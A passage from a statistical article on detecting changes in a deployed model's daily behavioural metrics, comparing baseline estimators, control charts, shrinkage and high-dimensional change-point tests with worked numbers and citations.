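An example with two uncorrelated metrics shows how a test can do worse than chance. In a long record with no change, T² exceeds its 5% threshold of 6.0 on 5% of days. If one metric makes an enormous jump halfway through, every day lies about half the jump from the pooled mean, and the pooled standard deviation is also about half the jump. That metric therefore contributes almost exactly 1 to T² every day. T² then exceeds the threshold only when the other metric contributes more than about 5.0, which happens on only about 2.5% of days.

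A recent change is somewhat more likely to be detected, because the few changed days lie further from the pooled mean. In the running example, even an arbitrarily large shift would have about an 11% chance of detection on any single day, if Σ is otherwise known and the threshold comes from the table. With an exact baseline, the shift of 0.3 standard deviations had a 12% chance.

### Covariance from successive differences

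The remedy that Sullivan and Woodall recommended measures variation between neighbouring days instead of around a common mean:

$$\hat\Sigma_D=\frac{1}{2(T-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(y_{t+1}-y_t)(y_{t+1}-y_t)^\top .$$

The difference between two independent days has covariance 2Σ, so dividing by two makes the estimate unbiased when nothing has changed. A single shift in the mean affects only the difference that straddles it. In the running example, using differences lowers the coefficient of ββᵀ from 0.12 to 1/58, or 0.017, without guessing k. The shift with D² = 100 then has an estimated D² of 37.

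This makes the estimator useful for weeks with several changes. The update to GPT-4o, the prompt patch and the rollback would contaminate three of the 29 differences.

Using successive differences reduces precision. By the approximation that Sullivan and Woodall used, the estimate has 2(T − 1)²/(3T − 4) degrees of freedom, which is about 20 for 30 days, compared with 25 for a pre-change baseline at k = 27. With 30 days in total, successive differences are more precise than the pre-change baseline only when 20 or fewer days precede the candidate.

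Successive differences also have several blind spots:

- If the variance changed, the later days still inflate the estimate by 0.12δ, compared with 0.13δ for the pooled covariance.
- A single outlying day enters two differences, which masks it about as much as pooling does.
- If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3, the estimate captures only 70% of the variance, and ordinary days look unusual.

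They also don't correct the estimated mean, so the developer still needs to measure deviations from a pre-change mean or accept the bias of (m/T)β. A threshold is also hard to find when there are many metrics. Williams and colleagues recommend using the chi-squared table for p metrics only when the record has more than p² + 3p observations. With 50 metrics and one observation a day, that is 2,650 days, or more than seven years. Their more accurate approximation for short records covers fewer than ten metrics.

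### Power that falls as the change grows

Econometricians usually can't assume that observations are independent, so they divide a shift by an estimate of the long-run variance, which is the ordinary variance plus twice the sum of the covariances between observations at every lag. Pooling data from before and after the shift can distort this estimate even more than it distorts the ordinary variance, because the shift biases every covariance in the sum.

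If a metric's daily values are independent with variance 1, its long-run variance is also 1. When its mean shifts by four standard deviations halfway through 100 days, the mean of each half lies two standard deviations from the pooled mean. This adds 4 to the estimated variance and nearly as much to the estimated covariance at each short lag. An estimate of the long-run variance that sums the covariances up to lag two, with equal weights, is too high by about 19. One that sums them up to lag ten is too high by more than 70.

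With a fixed number of lags, the estimated standard deviation eventually grows in proportion to the shift, so the statistic levels off. But a shift resembles strong autocorrelation, so a rule that chooses the number of lags from the data tends to choose more of them as the shift grows. The statistic then falls, and the test can lose power as the shift grows, a problem called non-monotonic power (Vogelsang, *Sources of nonmonotonic power when testing for a shift in mean*, 1998). *Spectral Density Bandwidth Choice* (Crainiceanu and Vogelsang, 2001) identified such rules as an important source of the problem and found that power keeps rising with some fixed numbers of lags.

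One solution is to subtract an estimate of the mean that can change over time. *Tests for changing mean with monotonic power* does this by measuring deviations from a nonparametric regression instead of from one overall mean. Differencing can also be adapted to dependent data. *Adaptive Change Point Inference for High Dimensional Time Series with Temporal Dependence* (2025) combines observations several steps apart, using weights that sum to zero so that a constant mean cancels out.

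Wider spacing, however, leaves more of the shift in the estimate. Subtracting the value a week earlier from each day's value also removes the weekday pattern, but the 30 days give only 23 such differences, four of which straddle the change. The coefficient of ββᵀ rises from 0.017 to 0.087, not far below the pooled 0.12. *Adaptive Ridge-Regularized Hotelling Change-Point Tests for Functional Data* (2026) proves that this contamination vanishes in long records if the square of the number of lags becomes small relative to the number of observations. For seven lags and 30 days, that ratio is 49/30, so the proof offers little reassurance.

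Shao and Zhang (2010), in *Testing for Change Points in Time Series*, avoid estimating the long-run variance. They use self-normalisation, which divides the statistic by another quantity that grows with the same unknown variance, so that the variance cancels. An earlier version computed the divisor as if nothing had changed, and it lost power against large shifts because numerator and denominator both grew. Shao and Zhang compute the divisor separately on each side of the candidate. For one metric, and up to a constant, it is the square root of

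$$V_k^2=\sum_{t=1}^{k-1}R_t^2+\sum_{t=k}^{T}R_t^2 ,$$

where $R_t$ is the running sum of deviations from the mean of day t's own segment. When k is right, a shift in the mean cancels from both sums.

Estimating the baseline from all the data works best when the change falls well inside a long record. *Location-Adaptive Change-Point Testing for Time Series* (2021) describes a severe loss of power when the change comes very early or very late, and attributes it to the unequal lengths of the two segments. The developer's change comes late, after 87% of the record. The method also assumes a steady noise level. *Self-normalised change point tests that remain pivotal under non-stationarity* (2026) points out that the usual self-normalised CUSUM loses its standard null distribution when the variance drifts over time, and proposes a replacement.

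### Splitting the record at the change

If the days are independent, the same idea gives a covariance estimate. It is the sum, over the days on both sides of k, of the outer product of each day's deviation from its segment mean, divided by T − 2. With the right k, a shift in the mean no longer biases the estimate, which keeps 28 degrees of freedom. For the running example, the four choices compare as follows.

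| Covariance estimate | Needs k | Degrees of freedom | Coefficient of ββᵀ | Measured distance when D² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | no | 29 | 0.12 | 7.7 |
| Successive differences | no | about 20 | 0.017 | 37 |
| Within segments | yes | 28 | 0 | 100 |
| Pre-change | yes | 25 | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the data at the wrong date loses much of the benefit. If the model changed on day 24 and the developer splits at day 27, three changed days remain in the earlier segment and the coefficient of ββᵀ rises to 0.095. Liu, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Change Point Detection and Identification for High Dimensional Linear Models*, therefore first estimate the date by finding where the two sides differ most, then compute the variance around that split. They prove that this variance estimate converges to the true variance whether or not a change occurred. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024),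 in *Change Point Detection for High-dimensional Linear Models*, also discard observations near the estimated date, to protect against a small error in it, and weight each side's variance by its share of the record.

Both articles assume that the change doesn't fall at the very start or end of the record, and their guarantees are for long records. Choosing the split where the two sides differ most makes the remaining variance look too small when nothing has changed, so a shuffling test has to repeat the search for the split in every shuffle.

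A likelihood-ratio test goes further and fits a separate mean and covariance to the data on each side of a possible change point. *Change-point detection of mean vector or covariance matrix shifts* (2000) computes such a ratio after splitting the data at each observation in turn. The statistical software JMP compares the two separate fits with one pooled fit, according to its *Statistical Details for Change Point Detection*. Pooling does no harm here, because a large shift makes the pooled model fit badly, which strengthens the evidence of a change. But with 50 metrics the statistic has 1,325 degrees of freedom, and four days of data can't determine a 50 × 50 covariance matrix.

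The within-segment covariance assumes less about the later days, only that they vary in the same way as the earlier ones. It is most useful for looking back at a change in the middle of a record. If the model changed on day 16, a pre-change baseline would have 14 degrees of freedom and the within-segment estimate would have 28. If the change is four days old, the within-segment estimate adds only three degrees of freedom to the baseline's 25, and those three come from days whose variance may also have changed.

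## When lower bias is worth higher variance

A pre-change baseline has less bias than a pooled one but rests on fewer days. For the mean of a single metric, this trade-off has an exact break-even point. The usual yardstick is the mean squared error, which is an estimator's squared bias plus its variance. Let σ² be the metric's variance and β its shift. The pre-change mean has no bias and a variance of σ²/(k − 1). The pooled mean has the smaller variance σ²/T but also the bias (m/T)β. The pre-change mean is therefore more accurate when

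$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k-1}<\frac{\sigma^2}{T}+\frac{m^2\beta^2}{T^2}.$$

Since T = m + k − 1, this simplifies to

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^2>\frac1m+\frac1{k-1}.$$

The square root of the right-hand side is the standard error, in units of σ, of the difference between the later days' average and the earlier days' average. The pre-change mean is therefore better when the shift exceeds this standard error.

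In the running example, the break-even shift is 0.54σ. The developer's metrics moved by only 0.3σ, so the pooled mean is slightly more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.035σ² against 0.038σ². A longer history would barely lower the break-even shift, which can't fall below 0.5σ with four later days.

For a single metric, a test at the 5% level has only a 17% chance of detecting a shift of one standard error, which is about the break-even point. An 80% chance requires a shift of 2.8 standard errors, or 1.5σ here, and at that size the pooled mean has almost twice the mean squared error of the pre-change mean. With many metrics, a joint test can detect shifts that are each well below break-even. If Σ is known and the mean is estimated from the 26 earlier days, the joint T² test on the four-day average has about a 42% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3σ in each of 50 metrics.

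The same comparison for a metric's variance gives the smallest increase at which the pre-change estimate becomes more accurate. The table assumes that the data are normally distributed and include four days after the change.

| Days in record | Days before change | Break-even shift in mean | Break-even rise in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.87σ | 118% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.65σ | 56% |
| 21 | 17 | 0.56σ | 41% |
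| 30 | 26 | 0.54σ | 38% |

Pooling is more useful when the record is short, especially for estimating the variance. With only two earlier days, leaving out the later four improves the estimate only if the variance has more than doubled.

### A better mean doesn't always make a better test

Mean squared error judges the baseline by itself, but a test uses the difference between the later days and the baseline. The pooled mean contains those later days, which leads to a simple identity:

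$$\bar y_{\text{later}}-\hat\mu=\frac{k-1}{T}\left(\bar y_{\text{later}}-\bar y_{\text{earlier}}\right).$$

With the change date fixed at day 27, pooling multiplies the before-and-after difference by 26/30 for any data, so the shift and the noise shrink by the same factor. A threshold set by shuffling adjusts to match, so the test's decisions are the same with either mean. For a given Σ, this holds exactly for T² on the later average and for a test that uses only the score $U_\tau$.

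The full statistic $Q_k$ is an exception because it squares A, the measure of agreement between days, which discards A's sign. Deviations from a pooled mean must sum to zero, so they disagree slightly. In the running example with known Σ, A averages −10 when nothing has changed and about +10 after the shift of 0.3σ, so the two cases look alike after squaring. Subtracting the average A of the shuffles before squaring would fix this, and the problem fades as shifts grow.

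Otherwise, the pooled covariance harms the T² chart more than the pooled mean does. Sullivan and Woodall attribute the pooled chart's failure to a badly estimated covariance matrix. Williams and colleagues report that when the chart keeps the pooled mean but estimates the covariance from successive differences, the chance of a signal rises with the size of the shift.

Scanning over dates also breaks the equivalence, because the factor (k − 1)/T differs between candidate dates. Pooling keeps 54% of the squared before-and-after difference at day 23 and 87% at day 29, so a scan that takes the largest raw statistic will rank the dates differently under the two baselines. Giving each date its own p-value removes this difference in scale.

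### VC* against VC

Martin and colleagues compared the two baselines by simulation. They used 15 metrics and four days of data after the change, and tried every record length from 6 to 30 days. All pairs of metrics had the same correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.8. The change affected either the means or the variances, and its size gave VC* 80% power with 20 days of uncorrelated metrics. Both tests set the off-diagonal entries of the estimated covariance matrix to zero, whatever the true correlation.

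| True correlation | Change in means | Change in variances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | similar power | VC better in short records, comparable from T = 21 |
| 0.5 | VC* better | VC* better |
| 0.8 | VC* better | VC* better |

The result for uncorrelated variances agrees with the break-even figures. In a six-day record, VC* estimates each variance from two days, which gives it one degree of freedom, while VC has five. The values on two days can easily be close together by chance, and dividing by the resulting tiny variance produces a very large statistic, so the threshold has to be higher. In a 21-day record, VC* has 16 degrees of freedom and VC has 20, and the difference hardly matters.

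Given the identity above, similar power for uncorrelated mean shifts also makes sense, because a widespread shift changes each metric's own variance only slightly.

Correlation made both tests much weaker. When 15 metrics have a common correlation of 0.5, their shared fluctuation has 8 times the variance of a single metric. A test that ignores the correlations adds up the metrics as if they were independent, so this fluctuation dominates the total. The shift contributes the same amount as it would with uncorrelated metrics, but the standard deviation of the summed squares in $U_\tau$ is 2.1 times as large, and 3.2 times as large at a correlation of 0.8.

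If the test had used the true covariance matrix, correlation would have made these changes easier to detect, because most of a random shift lies in directions where correlated metrics vary little. The average squared joint distance of the simulated mean shifts is nearly twice as large at a correlation of 0.5 as it is for uncorrelated metrics, and almost five times as large at 0.8.

It is less clear why VC* did better than VC on correlated metrics. The bias in the means and individual variances doesn't depend on the correlations, so the pooled baseline was no more biased here than with uncorrelated metrics. Martin and colleagues conclude that lower bias outweighs higher variance in most scenarios, but in this simulation VC* was consistently better only where both tests wrongly treated the metrics as independent. That result is still relevant to a developer with 50 correlated metrics and 30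 days, who would also have to treat the metrics as independent.

The simulation didn't test the effect of estimating a full covariance matrix. For 15 metrics, that means estimating 120 distinct variances and covariances instead of 15 variances, so losing four days could matter much more. The comparison also used only one size of change for each type. Smaller changes would have been a harder test for VC* because they cause less bias for it to avoid.

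### Control charts with an estimated baseline

VC* allows for error in its baseline by re-estimating the baseline in every shuffle. A conventional control chart uses the baseline from one reference sample for a long time and sets its threshold as if that baseline were exact. The new observations are not part of the reference sample, so the identity no longer applies and errors in the mean directly affect the false-alarm rate.

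Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, simulated the simplest such chart, which raises an alarm when one measurement falls more than three standard deviations from the mean. These are the run lengths when nothing has changed:

| Reference observations | Average run length | Standard deviation of run length |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,106 | 8,923 |
| 100 | 574 | 1,218 |
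| 300 | 428 | 561 |
| 2,000 | 379 | 398 |
| Exact baseline | 370 | 370 |

Quesenberry found that a poorly estimated baseline makes very short runs before a false alarm more common. A few extremely long runs raise the average, so false alarms seem rarer. He recommended at least 300 observations for the baseline, but it took about 2,000 for the chart to behave essentially as if the baseline were exact.

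Both effects can occur together because the average run length is the average of 1/q, where q is the daily false-alarm probability that a particular baseline produces. Jiang and Yang (2026) point out in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* that this generally differs from 1 divided by the average q. Suppose a chart is meant to have a q of 0.27%, but half of all reference samples give 1% and the other half 0.1%. The expected run lengths are then 100 and 1,000 days, which average 550 instead of the intended 370. Yet the chance of a false alarm within 30 days is 26% for the first half and 3% for the second, or about 14% overall, compared with the intended 8%. *Run length distributions and economic design of X̄ charts* likewise finds that an unknown variance makes both very short and very long runs more likely.

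Charts that accumulate evidence are more sensitive to an error in the estimated mean, because the error resembles a small persistent shift. For example, a CUSUM that looks for increases in one metric, with an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations and a threshold of 4, has an average run length of about 340 days if the mean is exact, by a standard approximation. If the developer's 26-day mean is one standard error too low, the run length falls to about 100 days, and if it is one standard error too high, the run length rises to about 1,360. With 1,000 reference days, errors of one standard error still change the run length to about 275 and 420 days, respectively. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) also reports a substantial effect at 1,000 observations for a CUSUM with an estimated mean.

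Charts based on the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which gives recent observations more weight than old ones, have similar problems. *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* (Jones, Champ and Rigdon, 2001) found that estimating the parameters can substantially increase false alarms and make the chart less sensitive to real changes.

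With several metrics, average run lengths tend to fall instead of rise. An error in either direction in any of the estimated means increases the average squared distance of a normal day from the baseline, and errors in the inverse covariance matrix increase it further. As the number of metrics grows, fewer reference samples happen to produce the very long runs that raise the average in Quesenberry's table.

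*On the Efficient Monitoring of Multivariate Processes with Unknown Parameters* (Abbas, Riaz and colleagues, 2020) shows how far a chart's run length can fall when its baseline is estimated from few samples. A moving-average chart set to a run length of 200, with a baseline estimated from 20 samples of three observations each, had an actual run length of 91 with two metrics, 36 with five and 9 with ten. Even with 500 samples, the run length for ten metrics was only 163. At some other settings with two metrics, it rose as high as 285, so the direction of the error depends on the chart's design as well as the number of metrics.

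The choice of measure matters too. In *Accounting for phase I sampling variability*, Saleh and Mahmoud (2017) studied how the run length of a multivariate EWMA varies between users with different reference samples. They found that almost every user's run length can fall below the intended value, and that excessive false alarms persist with larger reference samples. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) reports a much milder effect. With 25 reference samples of five, the run length is roughly 24 to 31 against a target of 30. But the paper's measure stops counting at the end of a short production run, so it can't capture very long run lengths.

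### How many days are enough?

The recommended sample sizes differ as widely as the charts. In *Effect of Phase I Sample Size on the Performance*, Dovoedo and Chakraborti studied a multivariate EWMA that uses the direction but not the size of each deviation. With 50 reference observations and an intended run length of 200, the run length they obtained was about 107 for two metrics and 91 for three. They needed about 2,000 observations to come within 5% of the target. Collecting that many daily averages would take five and a half years, compared with ten months for the 300 Quesenberry recommends.

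Adjusting the threshold reduces the number of observations needed. Jiang and Yang cite a correction by Albers and Kallenberg that cuts the number for a one-metric chart from about 300 to about 40. They stress that neither number is a general rule, because the requirement depends on the chart, the estimator and the kind of guarantee the user wants.

A higher threshold also delays detection, mainly of small changes. In one of Dovoedo and Chakraborti's settings with three metrics, a chart with 100 reference observations and a corrected threshold took 94 observations on average to detect a shift of 0.25 in one metric. With an exact baseline it took 66. For a shift of 1.5, the averages were 10 and 9.

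For T², a developer can work out the correction without knowing the true baseline. *Properties of the T2 Control Chart When Parameters Are Estimated* (Champ, Jones-Farmer and Rigdon, 2005) proved that the chart's run lengths on unchanged, normally distributed data don't depend on the true μ and Σ. The developer can therefore simulate uncorrelated metrics with mean 0 and variance 1, using the actual number of metrics and reference days, and raise the threshold until the run length reaches its target. *Properties of Multivariate Control Chart with Estimated Parameters* (Champ and Jones-Farmer, 2007) extended this approach to EWMA and most CUSUM charts. The approach doesn't work for VC*, because its null distribution depends on the true correlations.

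Shuffling controls the false-alarm rate of a single VC* test on average over the possible orders of the days, but the developer sees only one order. If the first 26 days are unusually quiet, normal days will look suspicious for some time afterwards. The next day's baseline for a recent candidate will contain nearly all the same days, so one false alarm makes another more likely.

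## When metrics outnumber observations

The developer can estimate each metric's mean and variance fairly well from 26 baseline days, but estimates of how the 50 metrics vary together are much less reliable. T² and VC* need the inverse of the covariance matrix, which takes far more data to estimate than the variances do.

For normally distributed data and n baseline observations, the inverse of the sample covariance matrix is too large on average:

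$$E[\hat\Sigma^{-1}]=\frac{n-1}{n-p-2}\,\Sigma^{-1}\qquad (p<n-2).$$

Error in estimating Σ affects VC* more than T² because VC* scores use $\Sigma^{-2}$. The table gives both inflation factors for n = 26, the second for uncorrelated metrics with equal variances. The last column gives the chance that a T² test on the four-day average detects a shift when Σ is estimated from the 26 days. The shift is one that the test would detect 80% of the time if Σ were known.

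| Metrics | Inflation of Σ⁻¹ | Inflation of Σ⁻² | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 67% |
| 15 | 2.8 | 24 | 38% |
| 20 | 6.3 | 375 | 22% |

The test loses power because the inflation is uneven across directions. Inflation by a constant would be harmless, because a correct threshold would rise by the same factor. If 15 uncorrelated metrics all have variance 1, the true variance is 1 in every direction. But the Marchenko–Pastur theorem, which describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices, puts the variances estimated from 26 days between about 0.05 and 3.1, and chance determines which directions get the low estimates. T² then gives a deviation in the direction with the smallest estimated variance about 60 times the weight of one in the direction with the largest. With $\Sigma^{-2}$, the ratio is nearly 4,000.

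Once p reaches 26, the matrix has no inverse. The deviations of 26 days from their own mean span at most 25 dimensions, so with 50 metrics there are at least 25 dimensions in which the baseline doesn't vary. Any later day that differed from the baseline mean in one of those dimensions would look infinitely unusual.

### Shrinking the correlations

VC* avoids this by pulling the estimated correlations towards zero. Let $\hat V$ be the diagonal matrix of the metrics' baseline variances and $\hat R$ their baseline correlation matrix. Martin and colleagues use

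$$\hat\Sigma^{*}(\phi)=\hat V^{1/2}\left[(1-\phi)\hat R+\phi I\right]\hat V^{1/2},\qquad 0\le\phi\le 1.$$

Shrinkage leaves the variances unchanged and multiplies every correlation by 1 − φ. At φ = 0 the estimate is the ordinary sample covariance, and at φ = 1 all correlations are zero. Each eigenvalue λ of $\hat R$ becomes (1 − φ)λ + φ, which is at least φ, so the matrix is invertible for any φ > 0.

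In the earlier example, refusal rate and reply length had a correlation of −0.8. The day when both were 1.5 standard deviations above their means had a squared distance of 22.5, and the day that fitted the usual pattern had 2.5. With φ = 0.5, the correlation becomes −0.4 and the squared distances become 7.5 and 3.2. With φ = 1, both squared distances are 4.5, so the test no longer separates the two days.

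When there are at least as many days as metrics, Martin and colleagues choose φ by simulation. They start from φ = 0.9, generate the null distribution of VC* from the estimated baseline and find the τ at which the test has 80% power. Then they compute the power against that τ for φ from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and keep the φ that gives the highest power. They repeat these steps five times or until they get the same φ twice in a row. Because the search varies only τ, it tunes the test for shifts in the mean, not changes in variance.

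When there are more metrics than days, the method skips the search and sets φ = 1. The main text gives no reason, and invertibility doesn't require it. A plausible reason is that the correlations are too noisy to be worth keeping. The estimated correlation between two unrelated metrics over 26 days has a standard deviation of 0.2, so about 61 of 1,225 unrelated pairs would show a correlation beyond ±0.39 by chance. A search that simulates data from such a matrix would tune φ to those chance correlations.

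The rule compares p with T, although the inverse depends on the k − 1 baseline days. On day 50, the developer's 50 metrics no longer outnumber the days, so the search would start to include φ = 0. But the baselines in a seven-day scan then contain only 42 to 48 days, too few for the unshrunk matrix to have an inverse. The developer would have to leave φ = 0 out of the grid until day 59.

### What it costs to ignore correlation

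With φ = 1, the mean score of VC* depends on the sum of the squared standardised deviations of the later days' average. If every pair of metrics has correlation α, the sum of p such squares has mean p and variance

$$2\sum_{i,j}R_{ij}^2=2p\left[1+(p-1)\alpha^2\right]$$

when nothing has changed. For independent metrics the variance would be 2p. The number of independent metrics that would give the same ratio of mean to standard deviation is

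$$p_{\text{eff}}=\frac{p}{1+(p-1)\alpha^2}.$$

| Common correlation | 10 metrics | 50 metrics | 200 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 34 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 17 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Fifty metrics with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 count as about four independent metrics. Logging more metrics of the same kind hardly helps, since the effective number can't exceed 1/α², where α is the pairwise correlation.

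In the running example, with uncorrelated metrics and a known baseline, the four-day average had a 49% chance of detecting shifts of 0.3 standard deviations. If the metrics instead have a correlation of 0.5, and half rise by 0.3 while half fall by 0.3, a test that ignores the correlation (φ = 1) detects the change about 8% of the time. A test that uses the true covariance matrix would detect it 89% of the time, because correlated metrics rarely move apart like that by chance. If all 50 metrics rise together, the shift looks like their ordinary shared fluctuation, and the chance of detecting it is only 6% using the true correlations and 13% ignoring them. Setting φ = 1 therefore reduces detection most when a change breaks the metrics' usual pattern.

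The developer can estimate the effective number without relying on any single correlation. Yan, Zhuang and Feng (2026), in *Analytically Calibrated Upper L-Statistics for High-Dimensional Mean Change-Point Testing*, use the squared inner product of two independent days' standardised deviations, whose expectation is $\mathrm{tr}(R^2)$, the sum of all squared correlations. Dividing p² by this sum gives the effective number. To limit the effect of a change, they work with successive differences and take the median over several blocks of the record. Thirty days provide hundreds of pairs to average over when estimating this one sum.

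### VC* against other tests

The main evidence that VC* works with more metrics than days is a simulation by Martin and colleagues with 50 metrics and records of 30, 60 or 90 days. In each record, a change affected the last two to seven days. For each setting, they chose the size of the change so that VC* had 80% power with four changed days. They then ran Hotelling's T², the CUSUM and a test called sample divergence on the same data.

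Sample divergence requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It equals twice the average distance between days on opposite sides of the candidate date, minus the average distance within each side. The distance between two days is the sum of the absolute differences in their metrics, so the test needs no covariance matrix.

VC* and its mean-only and variance-only versions did best in most settings. However, sample divergence was more powerful than VC* for shifts in the mean at T = 30, an exception that matters to the developer.

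Two features of the comparison may explain this. All the simulated metrics had variance 1, so sample divergence could add raw differences, while VC* had to divide by variances estimated from a short baseline. Sample divergence also got a separate p-value for each candidate date, whereas VC* took the largest raw $Q_k$. Error in the baseline mean distorts that maximum most in short records. For the earliest candidate in a seven-day scan, this error raises the agreement score A by 1.7 standard deviations at T = 30 but by less than 0.5 at T = 90. Giving VC* a p-value for each date might close the gap.

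The simulation also favoured φ = 1. The true covariance matrix was the identity, so setting the estimated correlations to zero removed only noise, and each of the 50 metrics added separate information. Behavioural metrics are correlated, and the simulation with correlated metrics compared VC* only with VC, so it doesn't show whether VC* still outperforms the other tests.

Hotelling's T² was a weak comparison here because the version tested looks for the most extreme single day. Much of VC*'s lead over it therefore comes from averaging four days instead of judging each one alone, a difference of 49% against 12% in the running example.

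The CUSUM is harder to judge because the formula that Martin and colleagues print differs from Crosier's recursion, given earlier. It adds the absolute value of each deviation to the sum, so deviations in opposite directions no longer cancel. It also compares the allowance √p with the squared length of the sum instead of the length. With 50 metrics, the deviations on an ordinary day have a squared length of about 50 and the allowance is 7.1, so the sum almost never returns to zero. On unchanged data, each metric's sum would grow by about 0.8 a day, and a shift of 0.3 would raise that rate by only 0.04. The printed formula may be a misprint that isn't in the code. If the simulations used it, we can learn little about Crosier's CUSUM from them.

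On the smartphone records of 41 patients, VC* found 99 change points, sample divergence 33, the CUSUM 32 and T² 31. The tests seldom flagged the same dates. The best-matched pair, T² and the CUSUM, shared 15% of their change points, and VC* and the CUSUM shared 2%. Nobody knows which of these changes were real. Martin and colleagues read VC*'s higher count as consistent with higher power, but VC* responds to agreement between neighbouring days, which ordinary persistence in a patient's habits also produces.

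### Few large shifts or many small ones

Testing each metric separately worked better than a joint test in the earlier example, where one of 50 metrics moved by 2.1 standard deviations. The gap widens as the developer adds unchanged metrics, because they add noise to the sum used in the joint test but barely affect the maximum used in the separate tests. The table assumes four changed days, uncorrelated metrics and a known baseline.

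| Metrics tested | Most extreme metric | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 85% |
| 50 | 83% | 49% |
| 100 | 78% | 34% |

Bastian, Tieplova and colleagues (2026), in *Change Point Detection and Localization in High-Dimensional Time Series*, base a monitor on the most extreme metric. The monitor starts with N observations known to be free of changes. At each later time, it compares the mean of these observations with the mean of a block of the latest ones, tries every possible block length, and keeps the largest weighted difference over all lengths and metrics. Short blocks catch abrupt changes, and long ones catch small changes that last.

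This procedure doesn't require inverting the covariance matrix. Correlation affects only the threshold, which Bastian and colleagues obtain by simulating normal data from the sample covariance matrix, and this works even if the matrix has no inverse. At a nominal level of 5% and with their recommended weighting, 2.3% to 3.8% of unchanged normal series with 100 to 1,600 metrics triggered an alarm within 100 observations. The statistic doesn't standardise the metrics, so the developer would have to do that first.

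In their simulations with N = 100 and another 50 observations after the change, the test detected a shift of 0.8 standard deviations in a single metric 49% of the time when there were 100 metrics and 41% when there were 200. When 50 metrics shifted by 0.5 standard deviations, the detection rates were 79% and 68%. These records are much longer than the developer's, but the results support the idea that a maximum can tolerate many irrelevant metrics.

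A developer rarely knows in advance whether a change will affect a few metrics or many. Yan and colleagues therefore sort the metrics by squared standardised shift and add up only the largest few values. The result is the maximum if they keep one value and the full sum if they keep them all. With 200 observations of 200 metrics, one to ten of which had changed, keeping about as many values as there were changed metrics worked best, and nearby choices did almost as well.

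Running several versions of the test and combining their p-values avoids having to choose one. The Cauchy rule does this by averaging tan(π(½ − p)) and converting the result back to a p-value. It combines p-values of 0.01 and 0.02 into 0.013, whereas a Bonferroni correction gives 0.02. The combined tests performed nearly as well as the best single version over a wide range of sparsity, but at a nominal 5% level they falsely detected a change in unchanged data 5.1% to 8.3% of the time.

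Yan and colleagues also applied the tests to 400 production records from a semiconductor factory, each with 361 measurements. Every version of the tests detected a change. The change most likely occurred during an overnight gap after record 229. The versions that kept 90% of the measurements placed it exactly there, while those that used only the largest one placed it at record 244. Many measurements had shifted, 86 of them significantly even after a Bonferroni correction, so using most of the measurements gave the better date.

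The method's theory assumes that each metric is strongly correlated with only a few others. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair of metrics violates this assumption, and so would a shift in the user mix that moves them all at once. The method is also retrospective and analyzes a finished record. With four days of data after the change, the developer could still keep only the largest shifts, but would need to set the threshold by shuffling the data.

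More metrics can also make a change easier to locate. Ray Choudhury and Xie studied records of only 40 observations with up to 5,000 metrics in *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (2026). Their statistic resembles sample divergence, but it measures the distance between two observations by how often another observation's value falls between theirs, averaged over the metrics. This makes it insensitive to units and outliers. When 5% of the metrics moved by one standard deviation after observation 15, the statistic located the change exactly 3% of the time with 200 metrics, 33% with 1,000 and 90% with 5,000.

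The improvement occurs because the share of metrics that change stays fixed as the number of metrics, p, grows. The total evidence of a change then grows in proportion to p, while independent noise grows only in proportion to its square root. Fifty metrics that all measure reply length wouldn't give this improvement, because they share the same noise. The statistic also treats each metric separately, so it can't detect a change that affects only the correlations between metrics.

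### A better way to shrink

More refined estimators fall between keeping all the noisy correlations and discarding them all. *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (Malinas, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out how the choice affects detection delay. It uses a CUSUM that each day adds the log-likelihood ratio of the post-change distribution versus the baseline, and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative. A threshold of b guarantees an average run length of at least $e^b$.

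They assume that the baseline is known exactly and estimate the post-change distribution from a sliding window of n recent days. In the limit where p and n grow in proportion, the worst-case average delay is approximately

$$\frac{b}{p\,(d-e)}.$$

Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per metric between the true post-change distribution and the baseline. It measures the evidence each day after the change would provide if both distributions were known. The error e is the divergence per metric between the true post-change distribution and its estimate. If e is half of d, the delay doubles.

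For the developer's shift of 0.3 standard deviations in uncorrelated metrics, d is 0.3²/2 = 0.045. If the window has twice as many days as metrics, the sample covariance matrix gives an e of about 0.35, even if the change didn't affect the covariances, so the CUSUM would drift down after the change instead of up. For 50 metrics, e falls below d only when the window contains about a year of days after the change.

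Shrinkage estimators keep the principal directions of the sample covariance matrix but replace the estimated variance along each. Malinas and colleagues prove that a formula by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf asymptotically gives the shortest delay of any estimator in this class. The formula also works when p exceeds n. In the developer's case, the ideal shrinkage would set every variance back to 1, and e would be zero.

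VC* uses a simpler form of shrinkage that moves every eigenvalue of the correlation matrix towards 1 by the same proportion. The Ledoit–Wolf formula adapts to the spread of the eigenvalues, so it might preserve a strong shared pattern among the metrics that φ = 1 erases. But the theorem doesn't show that this would improve VC*, which estimates the baseline and not the post-change distribution. The theorem also requires a window much shorter than √b. An average run length of a year corresponds to b = 5.9, which makes √b 2.4 days, so a daily monitor is far from meeting this condition. Malinas and colleagues report no simulations that would show how well the result holds when the condition isn't met.

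### Fewer metrics or shorter periods

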